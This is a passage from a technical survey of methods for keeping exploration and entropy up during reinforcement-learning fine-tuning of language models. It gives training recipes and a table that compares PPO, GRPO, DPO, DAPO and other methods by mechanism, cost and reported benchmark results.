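Practical recipes combine several controls. NVIDIA's prolonged training used a small KL penalty, resets of the reference policy, clipping limits of 0.2 below and 0.4 above, and 16 sampled responses per prompt. It also used a sampling temperature of 1.2, which raised entropy at the start, but a high temperature alone only delayed entropy collapse. The team doubled the number of responses per prompt for runs six and seven of eight.

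Two of the 2026 studies used simpler settings. Wang and colleagues used DAPO's clipping limits and prompt filtering, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Chen and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero and drew eight responses per prompt. These are research recipes for models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they don't show what laboratories use for their largest 2026 models.

### The methods compared

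A dagger (†) marks comparisons in which the methods differed in model, computing budget or tuning. Benchmarks and models also differ between rows, so a larger gap in one row doesn't mean its method is better.

| Method | What drives exploration | What restrains it | Extra cost | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Random sampling | Clipping, often a KL penalty | A critic network | Yue and colleagues: pass@1 of 26.8% and pass@256 of 69.2%, starting model 10.2% and 69.1% |
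| GRPO | Random sampling, with large advantages for rare successes | Clipping, and no signal when all rewards are equal | Several responses per prompt | Yue and colleagues, same test: 25.1% and 68.3% |
| DPO on recorded pairs | Nothing during training | The recorded pairs and the reference policy | None, since it samples nothing | Lambert: slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons † |
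| XPO | A term that makes the reference policy's responses less likely | The KL penalty built into DPO | New responses and judgements in each round | Xie and colleagues: 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, DPO 27.3%, within the variation between seeds |
| HAEPO | Entropy of the response weights | Larger weights for likely responses, and a KL term | Little beyond GRPO | Trivedi and colleagues: average rating of 4.4 for a few summaries, GRPO 3.9 † |
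| DAPO | A higher upper clipping limit | The unchanged lower limit | Three to six times as many samples per batch, because of prompt filtering | *DAPO*: 38% on AIME 2024 with the higher limit, 36% without |
| Adaptive entropy bonus (AER) | Entropy on prompts the model rarely solves | A target for entropy | Computing entropy over the vocabulary | Zhang and colleagues: average of 55.4%, GRPO 46.0% |
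| KL-Cov | Limits on the updates that reduce entropy most | A KL penalty on the selected tokens | Small | The verl developers: average of 52.2%, GRPO 45.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | Variety in the reference policy | Distance from the latest reference | A frozen copy of the model | NVIDIA: 14.7 points above the starting model in mathematics † |
| Replay | Solutions from earlier in training | The range of past successes | An extra batch in each step | Shen, Milani and colleagues: 41.3%, standard training 34.4% † |
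| Inverse probability scaling | Larger rewards for rare outcomes | A cap on the increase | Grouping responses by outcome | *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*: 43.9% of valid causal graphs found, GRPO 16.0% |
| RepExp | A bonus for unusual hidden states | The reward for correctness | About 4% more GPU time | Tuyls and colleagues: as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as GRPO in 256 |
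| OrderGrad | More weight on the best of several responses | Little training on easy prompts | About a millisecond of sorting | Parmas and colleagues: higher pass@k from averaging the top few responses than from using only the best |
| BBG | Updates only on rarely solved problems | No training on problems solved half the time or more | Extra responses to fill each batch | Chen and colleagues: pass@256 of 63.3% on AIME 2025, GRPO 46.7% † |
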